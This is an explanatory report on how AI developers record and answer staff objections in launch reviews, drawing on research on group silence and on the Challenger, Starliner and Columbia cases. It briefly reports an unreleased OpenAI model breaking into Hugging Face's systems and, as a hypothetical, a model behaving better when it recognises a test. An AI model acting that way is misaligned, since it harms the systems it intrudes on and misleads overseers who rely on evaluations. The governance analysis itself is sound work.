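# Dissent in AI launch decisions: recording objections, attributing them and acting on warnings

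## How AI companies decide to launch, and where a staff objection can enter

Before an AI company releases a new model, it holds a launch review to decide whether to approve, delay or refuse the release. Staff test the model and write up what they find. Senior colleagues read the write-up and give advice, and one person or body, the decision-maker, has the final say. An objection, or dissent, is a stated disagreement with the proposed launch, its conditions or the evidence for it. Someone can object without thinking that anybody has broken a rule.

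The largest developers publish policies on how they run these reviews for the most severe risks. Most of what outsiders know comes from those policies and from company announcements, which are much better evidence of what a company has promised than of what its staff do.

In early August 2026, OpenAI staff tested the coding and hacking abilities of a model called Astra. Based on the results and expert assessments, the company concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and monitored every use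 of the model as an agent.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed eleven days later. It also responded to a separate incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models meant for deployment, and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. After more tests, OpenAI judged that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. It announced this on September 1 in *Path to Astra*.

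OpenAI wrote the two August posts as "we". It does not mention its advisory group in them, name the people who reached the conclusion, or say whether any employee thought the pause was too short. The place to look for where such an employee could have objected is the company's written procedure.

### OpenAI: two reports, an advisory group and one decision-maker

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) sets out that procedure. It covers three areas of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Many objections fall outside this scope. For example, a tester who worries that a model could manipulate voters has no report in which to record that concern, because OpenAI removed persuasion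 from the framework in this version and now handles it through other policies.

For a model in scope, staff first run automated tests, with certain scores set in advance as warning signs. They compile the results in a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that should affect how the results are read. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a danger threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as having experts try to draw out dangerous behaviour.

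If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report. In it, staff list the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, how well those work, and any notable limitations of the information. They also assess the residual risk, which remains after safeguards are in place and which someone must accept for the launch to proceed. The group then recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes changes. OpenAI wants those further demands to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

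Staff can first raise an objection in the two reports. A tester who thinks the results understate the model's abilities can try to have that included in the Capabilities Report as an observation, and a colleague who distrusts a safeguard can record the doubt as a limitation. OpenAI does not promise a dissenting author a separate note, so whoever edits the report decides whether the objection stays in. It is disputed who now writes these reports. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team remains.

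The advisory group's chair "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG", including what the group recommends if its members split. A minority view can easily be left out at this point, because a summary of the majority view can hide it. Even a majority view could be left out, because OpenAI's wording doesn't bind the chair to a vote. The company's leadership appoints the chair and all the members for one-year terms, so people who object in the group owe their seats to the decision-maker they are advising.

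At OpenAI, the CEO or someone the CEO designates makes every final decision, including whether to accept residual risk. The company puts no special conditions on overriding an objection. It also clarifies that leadership can decide without the group's participation, so the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Here, filibustering would mean holding up a launch by never delivering a recommendation.

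There is a reasonable case for the clause, because advisers who can stall indefinitely hold a veto that nobody gave them, and one identifiable person should answer for the decision. Urgency is a weaker defence, since the framework already has a fast track for severe risks that develop quickly. But the clause as written applies even when advisers are not stalling, so leadership could launch before the group has met. There would then be no recommendation to override, and a member who had planned to object would never have formally done so.

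The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the CEO. It has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and demand reports, and the full board can reverse a launch decision or order a different course. Using these powers depends on directors learning that a decision may need their attention, but OpenAI does not commit to telling them when the group was divided or when the CEO rejected its advice.

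OpenAI promises to document the relevant reports to the group and the group's "decision and reasoning". Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, subject to limits for very sensitive information. This falls well short of a dissent record, which is a dated document containing the objection, its evidence, the action the objector wants and the decision-maker's reply. The framework also doesn't cover attribution, which means linking an objection or an override to a named person, a role or a group. OpenAI does not say whether anyone must record or answer an individual's objection. The group may well write down its disagreements as part of its reasoning, but the framework doesn't require this.

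A new version of the framework may change this. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way, and OpenAI said in a post that it would "evolve" the framework. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by early December 2026, so the April 2025 text still applies.

OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 and written to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and the new document refers readers to the older one for the details of launch decisions. The new framework widens the scope to include risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, and it brings back harmful manipulation as a risk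 category. But OpenAI thinks manipulation may be better handled by monitoring after release than by tests before it, so someone objecting to a launch over manipulation would have few test results to cite.

OpenAI's more useful addition is a documented justification for why a model's risks are acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification "may no longer hold". Many objections amount to such a condition ("this is safe only if the monitoring catches most attempts"), so a sympathetic drafter could include them there, but has no duty to do so or to credit anyone. OpenAI also lists employee escalation among the ways it detects safety incidents, and says it may hold a retrospective after an incident "if needed". A retrospective of this kind, often called a postmortem, is a written review of what happened, why, and what will change. Its writers are prone to hindsight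 bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was. A dated objection from before the launch would help them, but neither framework guarantees that one will exist.

OpenAI may have rules on disagreement that it does not publish, since for EU purposes the new document is only the public summary of a fuller internal one. In November 2026 OpenAI began hosting outside assessors from four organisations, and the protocols in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* have headings for dispute resolution and for discussions with employees. The arrangement could become another way for a staff member's doubts to reach someone outside the chain of command.

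### Anthropic: feedback that travels with the report

Anthropic comes closer to giving objections a formal route. The Risk Report is the central document under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, 2026. The report covers Anthropic's publicly deployed models and some internal ones, and in it the company must explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

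In-house experts draft the report. The company then asks for "comprehensive internal feedback" on it, focused on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The report and the feedback go to the CEO and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment and development. After approving the report, they must promptly share their decision, the report and the internal feedback with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors.

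At Anthropic, a critical comment should therefore reach the decision-makers before they decide and the overseers afterwards. OpenAI promises neither. Anthropic does not specify the comment's form, so it could arrive word for word with a name attached, or as one line in a digest of forty comments. The drafters "may" use feedback to improve the report. Anthropic's process requires some record of the feedback, since people must be able to pass it on. Like OpenAI, however, Anthropic does not require anyone to attribute the feedback or reply to it.

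Timing is the larger weakness. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and states that it will not publish one with each new model. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks, but the feedback steps are written for the Risk Report. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves launches between reports, and the policy does not require anyone to ask for objections to them. For some internal deployments, the next Risk Report must cover how the company made the decision and whether it still appears reasonable. An objection raised at that stage is too late to affect that deployment decision, though it can improve the next one.

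Employees' ability to object also depends on how much of the report they can read. Until July, Anthropic had to share the unredacted report with all staff holding regular clearance. Now at least 200 employees must receive it, and the rest of that group get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says it made the change because some information is important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to circulate widely, which is plausible for a growing firm. However, some employees will have to judge the report's argument without seeing all of it.

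Anthropic requires outside reviewers to examine a Risk Report in certain cases, such as when it covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers must say whether they disagree with the report's key claims and why, and Anthropic asks them to do so in a public document. It has no equivalent requirement for employees, who often know the model better. The board and the Trust normally learn of the decision after it is made. Their explicit approval is necessary only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

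### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind gives the final say to committees. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which it has since revised, staff check whether a model has reached a "critical capability level", a point at which it could do severe harm without extra safeguards. If it has, they write a safety case, an argument that the safeguards bring the risk down to an acceptable level. The model can go on general release only after a corporate governance body finds the case adequate. The company gives three councils as examples of such bodies, two inside Google DeepMind and one in Google's trust and safety organisation. The framework does not cover how a council decides when its members disagree, or how staff objections are recorded, attributed or answered.

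Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, gives that role to a leadership team. The team considers the assessment of residual risk, then approves the model, asks for more testing or requires more safeguards. Meta also said nothing about individual objections.

This seems to be the pattern across the industry. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has compared the published policies of many developers. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine things they tend to share, and a procedure for disagreement is not among them. The list does include accountability, meaning internal and external oversight "designed to encourage adequate execution" of the policy, but that concerns whether a company follows its own rules.

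### Objections, noncompliance reports and whistleblowing

Companies have built much stronger channels for reporting broken rules than for objecting to contested judgements. Noncompliance reporting means reporting that the company has broken its own safety policy, and whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger through a protected channel, inside or outside the company. An objection to a judgement may involve neither a breach nor wrongdoing, so the official channels may not be designed to handle it.

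A decision at Anthropic in February 2026 shows how a staff objection can fall outside the noncompliance channel. The company determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have triggered a further requirement. In the same update, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like", and it published a report on the model's sabotage risks despite its determination. A researcher there who read the same evidence and concluded that the model had crossed the threshold would have no violation to report, however good the argument, because the policy called for a determination and the company made one.

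In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had breached its policy by finishing a round of evaluations three days late, and said the risk was minimal. Yet under the current policy, an employee who reported such a lapse, anonymously or by name, would trigger a prompt investigation, a written finding and a mention in the quarterly update to the board, and would be protected from retaliation. The researcher with doubts about Opus 4.6 could count on none of this and would have to wait for a round of feedback on the next Risk Report.

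OpenAI's wording allows a slightly wider range of concerns. Any employee can raise concerns about violations of the framework "or about its implementation", and a broad reading of "implementation" would include a disagreement over evidence. But OpenAI's promise to track and investigate concerns covers only potential noncompliance.

Whistleblowing is poorly suited to disagreements about how much testing is enough. A hypothetical security engineer at OpenAI who thought in August 2026 that a two-week pause was too short would have had no secret to expose, because OpenAI had announced the pause publicly. The engineer might not believe that a disaster was likely, only that another two weeks of testing was worth the delay, and would struggle to describe that as wrongdoing or a specific danger. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind raised a related problem in an open letter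 of June 2024, arguing that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Some newer laws go further, but using even a broad law would turn a disagreement about evidence into an accusation against colleagues.

The number of objections that no channel covers depends on how a company writes its rules. If the rule is a deadline, anyone can see a breach. OpenAI's main rule is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the Safety Advisory Group assesses what is sufficient, so an employee who thinks the group got it wrong will find it hard to show that anyone broke the framework. Anthropic has moved in the same direction. Its earlier policies listed required controls for future models, but it now considers such lists "overly rigid" and prefers to describe the kind of argument a developer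 should be able to make. That may well be better risk management, but it also means that more of the serious disagreements about a launch will be objections to a judgement, for which the published procedures offer the least.

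## Why staff hold back concerns, and what draws them out

A procedure for handling objections works only if staff raise them. Suppose a tester at an AI company suspects, a week before launch, that a new model behaves better when it recognises a test. The tester is 40% confident that the effect is real and thinks that, if it is, the launch review has a one in four chance of acting on it. Speaking up therefore has about a 10% chance of making a difference. The downsides are much more certain, and include an awkward meeting, a friend whose work now looks careless and perhaps a reputation for being difficult. Because the company and the public would get most of the benefit while the tester bore nearly all of the downsides, the tester can have good reason to stay silent even when everyone else would be better off hearing the concern.

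The 40% can also shrink if nobody else has mentioned the effect, because the tester may assume that more experienced colleagues saw it and found an innocent explanation. Those colleagues may be making the same assumption. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, the social psychologist Charlan Nemeth argues that a majority gets its power from being unanimous, and that a single challenge, even a mistaken one, frees others to speak.

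### Fears, labels and unspoken rules

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees in fields such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals. Of these, 34 had at least once felt unable to tell a boss about an issue they thought was important. Only about half said they were generally comfortable raising concerns at work.

The employees most often kept quiet about the poor performance of a colleague or boss. But 35% had kept quiet about problems in how the organisation worked, and 22.5% about disagreements with its policies or decisions. Both subjects are closer to what launch reviewers need to hear. One man at a nonprofit told the interviewers, "When there are holes in the research process, we generally don't say anything".

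When the employees explained their silence, 30% said they feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer". Another 27.5% worried about damaging relationships they relied on, 25% thought that speaking up would change nothing, and 22.5% feared punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion. A fifth wanted to avoid harming somebody else, and almost a third pointed to their own inexperience or junior rank. Many gave more than one reason. A ban on retaliation therefore addresses a reason that fewer than one in four of these people gave, and it is much harder to write a policy that addresses the more common fear of being labeled.

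Milliken and her co-authors also thought that a pure cost-benefit account leaves out emotion. Frightened people recall frightening examples more easily, so they may overestimate the danger of speaking. Many of the employees had learned to be careful by watching what happened to others. Of the 34 who had stayed silent, 26 indicated that colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. So if a manager hears no objections before a launch, that is not good evidence that nobody has any.

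The study is better evidence about why employees keep quiet than about how many do or how often. It was small, its volunteers came from part-time MBA classes and knew the topic beforehand, and its percentages count anyone who had felt unable to speak up even once.

Some people never get as far as weighing costs. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied beliefs about speaking up that employees take for granted, starting with interviews at one large corporation and going on to surveys, four studies in all. They identified five such beliefs:

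- The boss will take criticism of a plan or process personally.
- Nobody should speak without solid data or a solution.
- Nobody should go over the boss's head.
- Nobody should embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up damages careers.

Detert and Edmondson found that many employees held these beliefs, and that taking them into account helped better explain why people stay silent at work. Employees applied them even to suggestions meant to help the company. People who hold such beliefs may not feel afraid at all. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes the researchers as writing that speaking up "seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place".

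The belief that staff need solid data to raise a concern is probably the most harmful one before an AI launch. Early evidence of a dangerous ability is often a handful of odd transcripts, and a tester who waits for a clean result may get it only after the release. A review chair could weaken this belief by explicitly asking for unproven worries.

Managers have some influence over whether staff speak up. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* describes three studies by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan: a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries. Feeling powerless was a key reason employees stayed silent. This effect was significantly weaker among those who saw their supervisor as open to input, according to IEDP's *Why Don’t Employees Speak-Up?*.

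### What speaking up has cost at AI companies

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage the company. The terms also forbade them to mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had recently left, refused and expected to give up most of his family's wealth.

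Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the promise was mutual, and said it was removing the terms from its standard exit paperwork.

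These terms probably didn't silence many people inside launch reviews, since employees often learned of them only on leaving. They did more to keep former staff from describing how the company had handled a warning. This also hurts current staff, who learn what happens to objectors largely from what they see and hear.

Thirteen people signed the "right to warn" letter, a June 2024 open letter on the limits of whistleblower protections. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to support open criticism and not to retaliate against staff who go public after other routes have failed. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and said staff could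 already use an anonymous hotline.

In *AI employees sound alarm*, published by Axios on November 24, Mills (2026) reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be safely released. The report drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Researchers told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several employees felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

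An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow for more security. Both spokespeople addressed how cautious their companies are, but not whether an employee who thinks a launch is unsafe can object and get an answer.

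Because the sources are anonymous, readers can't tell how many worked at each company, or how many had first taken their fears to a manager. Mills describes open debate inside both firms, so some staff do speak up. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead wrote publicly that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", but that post quoted an essay by Anthropic's CEO. Sharing the chief executive's general worry about speed is much easier than objecting to the particular model that colleagues hope to release next week.

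### How a group can miss what its members know

Even people who are quite willing to speak can leave out the fact that matters. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, explained how with an example that transfers easily to a launch review. Three reviewers must decide whether to launch a model now or delay it. There are seven reasons to delay and four to launch, all equally strong, so with full information the group should delay. But the reviewers start with different pieces of the evidence:

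| Reviewer | Reasons to delay they know | Reasons to launch they know | First preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 2, 3 | all four | launch |
| Y | 1, 4, 5 | all four | launch |
| Z | 1, 6, 7 | all four | launch |

Three reviewers each know of four reasons to launch and three reasons not to, so each prefers to launch. If they told each other everything, all three would change their minds. Psychologists call this a hidden profile because the reviewers can see the better option only by combining what they know.

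Discussion is unlikely to fix the problem. Suppose each of the three reviewers has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact known to only one of them then has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact known to all three has about a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³), because any of them might mention it. On average, they will mention 2.6 of the four reasons to launch and 2.5 of the seven reasons to delay. In practice the discussion would favour launching even more, since people also tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer.

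Stasser and Titus tested the idea on students who had to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, and the others had four each. Some groups of four read complete profiles. In other groups, each member read all of A's weaknesses but only two of A's strengths, although the group together had all eight. The researchers warned everyone that other members of their group might know things they didn't.

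When members had complete profiles, 83% of the groups chose A, compared with only 18% when the facts were scattered. Discussion made things slightly worse. In the groups where the researchers had tilted everyone's information towards candidate B, individual support for B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it. The seven groups that chose A with scattered facts each included at least two people who had favoured A from the start.

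In an AI launch review, some relevant facts can easily be known to only one person. Everyone may have seen the benchmark scores and the release plan, while only one tester knows about a strange transcript and only a security engineer knows that a monitoring tool failed twice last week. Each may think their own fact is too minor to delay the launch, and may privately lean towards release. In that case neither has an objection to hold back, so a policy that protects objectors won't bring the two facts together.

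### What disagreement adds

In Stasser and Titus's experiment, 12% of the groups given conflicting information found candidate A, against 24% of those given information that all pointed the same way, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers had expected groups whose members disagreed at the outset to examine the information more thoroughly and find candidate A more often. However, they had tried to produce disagreement only indirectly, through the information they handed out.

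In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues had students choose one of four applicants for a job as an airline pilot. The best applicant had seven strengths and three weaknesses, but each student's partial file showed only three of those strengths and all three weaknesses, which made the other applicants look better. The researchers first asked the students for their private preferences, then formed 135 groups of three according to whether the members agreed.

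| Group before discussion | Groups choosing the best applicant |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong applicant | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone had full information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped even when nobody started with the right answer. The groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and brought up 71% of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for the others. In one group that fully agreed, the members stated their preferences, saw that they matched and finished without exchanging any facts. A single dissenter helped as much as a three-way split.

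In a launch review, an objection can therefore be worth hearing even if it turns out to be wrong, because answering it brings out other evidence. However, about three-quarters of the disagreeing groups without a correct member still failed, and the difference from the unanimous groups was barely statistically significant. The students also knew that a correct answer existed and had no careers at stake, unlike dissenters in an AI review, who have no answer key and must keep working with the same colleagues.

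### Testing the usual remedies

Asking reviewers to write down a **private judgement before discussion** keeps the first or most senior speaker from setting everyone's view. It also shows the chair whether anybody disagrees. But the students in both hidden-profile experiments recorded a private preference before they met, and most groups whose facts were split among members still chose badly. The experimenters kept those preferences to themselves, whereas a launch review could circulate them. Even then, reviewers who saw only each other's yes and no votes would not learn about the strange transcript or the failed monitoring tool.

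It seems better to ask for evidence along with the verdict. According to a 2004 research review by Wittenbaum and colleagues, summarised in PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, people are more likely to share what only they know if they recall the relevant information before a meeting. Stasser and Titus had their students do this, and it was not enough by itself. *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content* describes an experiment in which participants who listed and organised all the information about the options were more likely to identify the best and the worst. The experiment tested individual decisions, but the result fits with the high success rates of the fully informed groups. A launch review could merge everyone's evidence into one list and have all members read it before anyone argues for a decision. Writing helps less when a person fears being labelled,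 unless the submissions are anonymous.

In a **premortem**, giving reasons a project might fail is part of each team member's task. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in a 2007 article, and *The premortem*, on the Jason Collins blog, sets out the steps. The leader tells the team to imagine that the project has failed spectacularly. Each member privately writes down every reason they can think of, including any they would normally leave out from politeness. The members then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until they have recorded them all. Afterwards the manager uses the list to strengthen the plan. In one of Klein's examples, a previously silent member of a military software team pointed out that the programs would run too slowly on the laptops used in the field. It turned out that the developers had a shortcut they had been reluctant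 to mention.

Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found in 1989 that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened produced about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Advocates of the technique often cite the 30% figure. Klein wrote that the study had found that imagining an event has already happened increases the "ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", but as the Jason Collins blog points out, this overstates what the researchers measured. They didn't assess whether the reasons were any good, so the finding is evidence only that the technique produces more concerns.

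Later tests of the premortem are somewhat encouraging. The same blog describes a 2010 experiment in which 178 students assessed a plan for a flu lockdown. The premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. In a 2016 study, Gallop and Bischoff gave teams of experienced programme managers and engineers a plan to fit a new fuse to a torpedo. An expert panel judged that the premortem teams found more risks that were both original and plausible than the brainstorming teams did. The premortem teams were also better at spotting rare, serious problems that people had missed in the real project behind the exercise. Of these studies, this one is probably the closest to a launch review.

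People can identify a risk and still not act on it. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023), ten teams listed an average of almost 18 reasons for failure each, including excessive complexity, but few scaled back their designs. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reported four studies with 2,345 participants, who were predicting sports results or pursuing personal goals. Premortems reduced overconfidence, but people blamed their imagined failures more on luck and other things outside their control, and they did no more than other participants to improve their results. If launch teams do the same, they will list many failures caused by hackers and reckless users, and few caused by the company's own inadequate testing. A chair can counter this by asking specifically for failures the company could have prevented, and by holding the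 session while there is still time to change the launch date.

A **devil's advocate**, someone whose job is to argue against the plan, may not bring all the benefits of sincere dissent, even if appointing one seems to avoid the bad feeling. Nemeth has tested this, and describes two of the experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In one, participants discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive, and all of them favoured a low sum. Some then met a group member who sincerely argued for a high sum, while others met a member whom the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate. Both members used exactly the same words. Participants who faced the sincere dissenter went on to consider both sides, whereas those who faced the devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending their original position.

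In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice typed the same scripted objections in every group. The accomplice was either a sincere dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to agree with it. Only sincere dissent led participants to produce more and better solutions afterwards. The advocate who agreed with the position did no better than the other two, although the only difference from the sincere dissenter was that the experimenter had asked the advocate to argue it.

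These experiments count thoughts and solutions, so they don't show that sincere dissent leads a group to the right decision. An appointed critic may well be better than none. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two reviews that found devil's advocacy improves group decisions, though they suspect the improvement may come from the more structured discussion.

Appointing a worried employee as the official critic protects that person, since nobody can call someone a troublemaker for doing an assigned job, but listeners find an argument easier to dismiss when they know the speaker is playing a part. A review chair who has a real dissenter available should therefore ask that person to speak from conviction, and keep the appointed critic for launches where nobody disagrees. Collecting written judgements before the meeting is an easy way to find out whether anyone disagrees.

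## How warnings lose force between the expert and the decision-maker

Staff who raise a concern before a launch rarely get to present it to the decision-maker themselves. Colleagues and managers pass it up, and each can weaken it, often without meaning to. Some of the best-documented cases come from NASA, because accident investigators questioned the people involved and published their answers.

### Challenger: engineers had to prove that launching was dangerous

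The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters, and hot gas escaped through it. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed them. The evening before, Thiokol's engineers had tried to stop the launch. Most of what outsiders know about that evening comes from testimony in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*.

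Forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time. On the coldest earlier flight, the O-rings had been at 53°F and more soot had blown past the first seal than on any other flight. In a teleconference that began at 8:45 p.m., Roger Boisjoly and other Thiokol engineers explained that cold rubber hardens and takes longer to seal. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then recommended against launching below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, told NASA that he couldn't recommend a launch either.

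NASA's managers disputed the recommendation. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by it, but that he would not launch over the contractor's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, argued that the data did not change the existing case for flying. Somebody pointed out that soot had also passed a seal on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly could not quantify his concern when asked.

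Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, and the Thiokol group talked privately for about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson made their case again, with a sketch and photographs of the soot, and stopped when they saw they weren't getting through. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, said the company had to make a management decision. He asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then decided without polling the engineers. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line, called the data inconclusive and recommended launching. Stanley Reinartz, a NASA manager, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

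Lund later tried to explain in testimony why he had changed his mind. In normal reviews, Thiokol had to convince Marshall that its boosters were ready. That evening, in his words, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and the engineers could not prove it.

Suppose the engineers had put the chance of a fatal leak at 15%. That risk would be far more than enough to stop the launch if Thiokol had to show that it was safe, but not if the engineers had to show that it was unsafe, because a normal flight was still the most likely outcome. Similarly, the tester's 40% confidence that a model behaves better when tested is a good reason to doubt that the tests show the model is safe, though it doesn't prove that the model is dangerous.

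Mulloy reasonably complained that Thiokol was proposing a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. A manager should ask hard questions about a late objection with little data behind it. Hardy also testified that nobody had been prevented from speaking. But the engineers' argument was that there was too little data. Mulloy later told the commission that the coldest test he knew of for the complete seal was at 40°F.

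Witnesses disagreed about how much NASA had pressed for the change. Mulloy denied that anyone at NASA had told Thiokol to reconsider, while Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, testified that the company "was directed to reassess" its data. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

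The objection then almost disappeared on its way up:

| Official | What they had heard about the seals before the launch |
|---|---|
| William Lucas, director of Marshall | Some Thiokol staff had first advised against launching below 53°F, but the matter was settled |
| Arnold Aldrich, shuttle programme manager | Nothing |
| Jesse Moore, NASA's head of space flight | Nothing |
| Gene Thomas, launch director | Nothing |

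Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Aldrich at about 11:30 that night, but they talked about the ships that would recover the boosters and briefly about ice. Mulloy explained that the seals were an issue for his own level of management, which had resolved it. This is probably the most important detail for an AI launch review. If managers pass up only open issues, an objection is closed once someone persuades the objector's boss to drop it, and the decision-maker never learns that it existed.

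Thomas testified that NASA would not have launched if he and his colleagues had known about the 53°F limit. Hindsight bias may have made him feel certain of this, but the officials with the power to stop the launch never had the chance to consider the warning.

### Starliner: a similar reversal, but the objectors prevailed

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station on its first crewed flight. Five of its thrusters failed on the approach, and the crew and mission control recovered four of them in time to dock. NASA and Boeing then argued for much of the summer about whether the astronauts should come home in the capsule.

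NASA's investigation, published in February 2026, based its findings about the organisation on 66 interviews. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) reports that some people felt NASA had to show Boeing's capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it was safe. One interviewee compared opposing the programme's position to "pushing a rock uphill".

Many staff thought that the leaders of NASA's commercial crew programme and of Boeing had made up their minds early. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) quotes an interviewee who recalled people asking, "Why bother? He's driving in one direction and that's what he wants." The investigators linked this perception to "organizational silence", though interviewees also described yelling in meetings. The management team published no agendas, so staff felt they had to attend every meeting in case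 the decision on how the crew would return was made there.

It was also unclear who had authority over what. According to SpaceQ (2026), the report found that the commercial crew programme, the space station programme and Boeing had overlapping roles. A chair who has already signalled a preference can do more damage in that situation, because people who disagree don't know where else to take their case.

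The Starliner objectors had support from outside the programme. The station programme, flight operations and NASA's technical authorities all felt that managers undervalued or ignored their input, but senior leaders intervened to get more data analysed before the final decision. NASA brought the capsule home without its crew in September 2024, and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX craft the following March.

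Starliner landed safely, so its return doesn't prove that the objectors were right about the thrusters that worried them. But a different thruster failed during the descent, and losing its one remaining backup would have killed any crew aboard. The findings about leadership also rely partly on accounts, collected afterward, of how people felt. When NASA announced the report, its administrator, Jared Isaacman, accepted the broader criticism and said the agency had let its goal of having two crew transport providers influence engineering and operational decisions.

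### Columbia: blocked requests and softened summaries

Experts sometimes lose an argument because they cannot get the evidence they need. In January 2003, about 82 seconds after the shuttle Columbia launched, a piece of insulating foam up to 27 inches long broke off its fuel tank. It hit the underside of the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour, according to a NASA (2011) teaching case based on the accident board's report. The damage let hot gas into the wing during re-entry on February 1, and all seven astronauts died.

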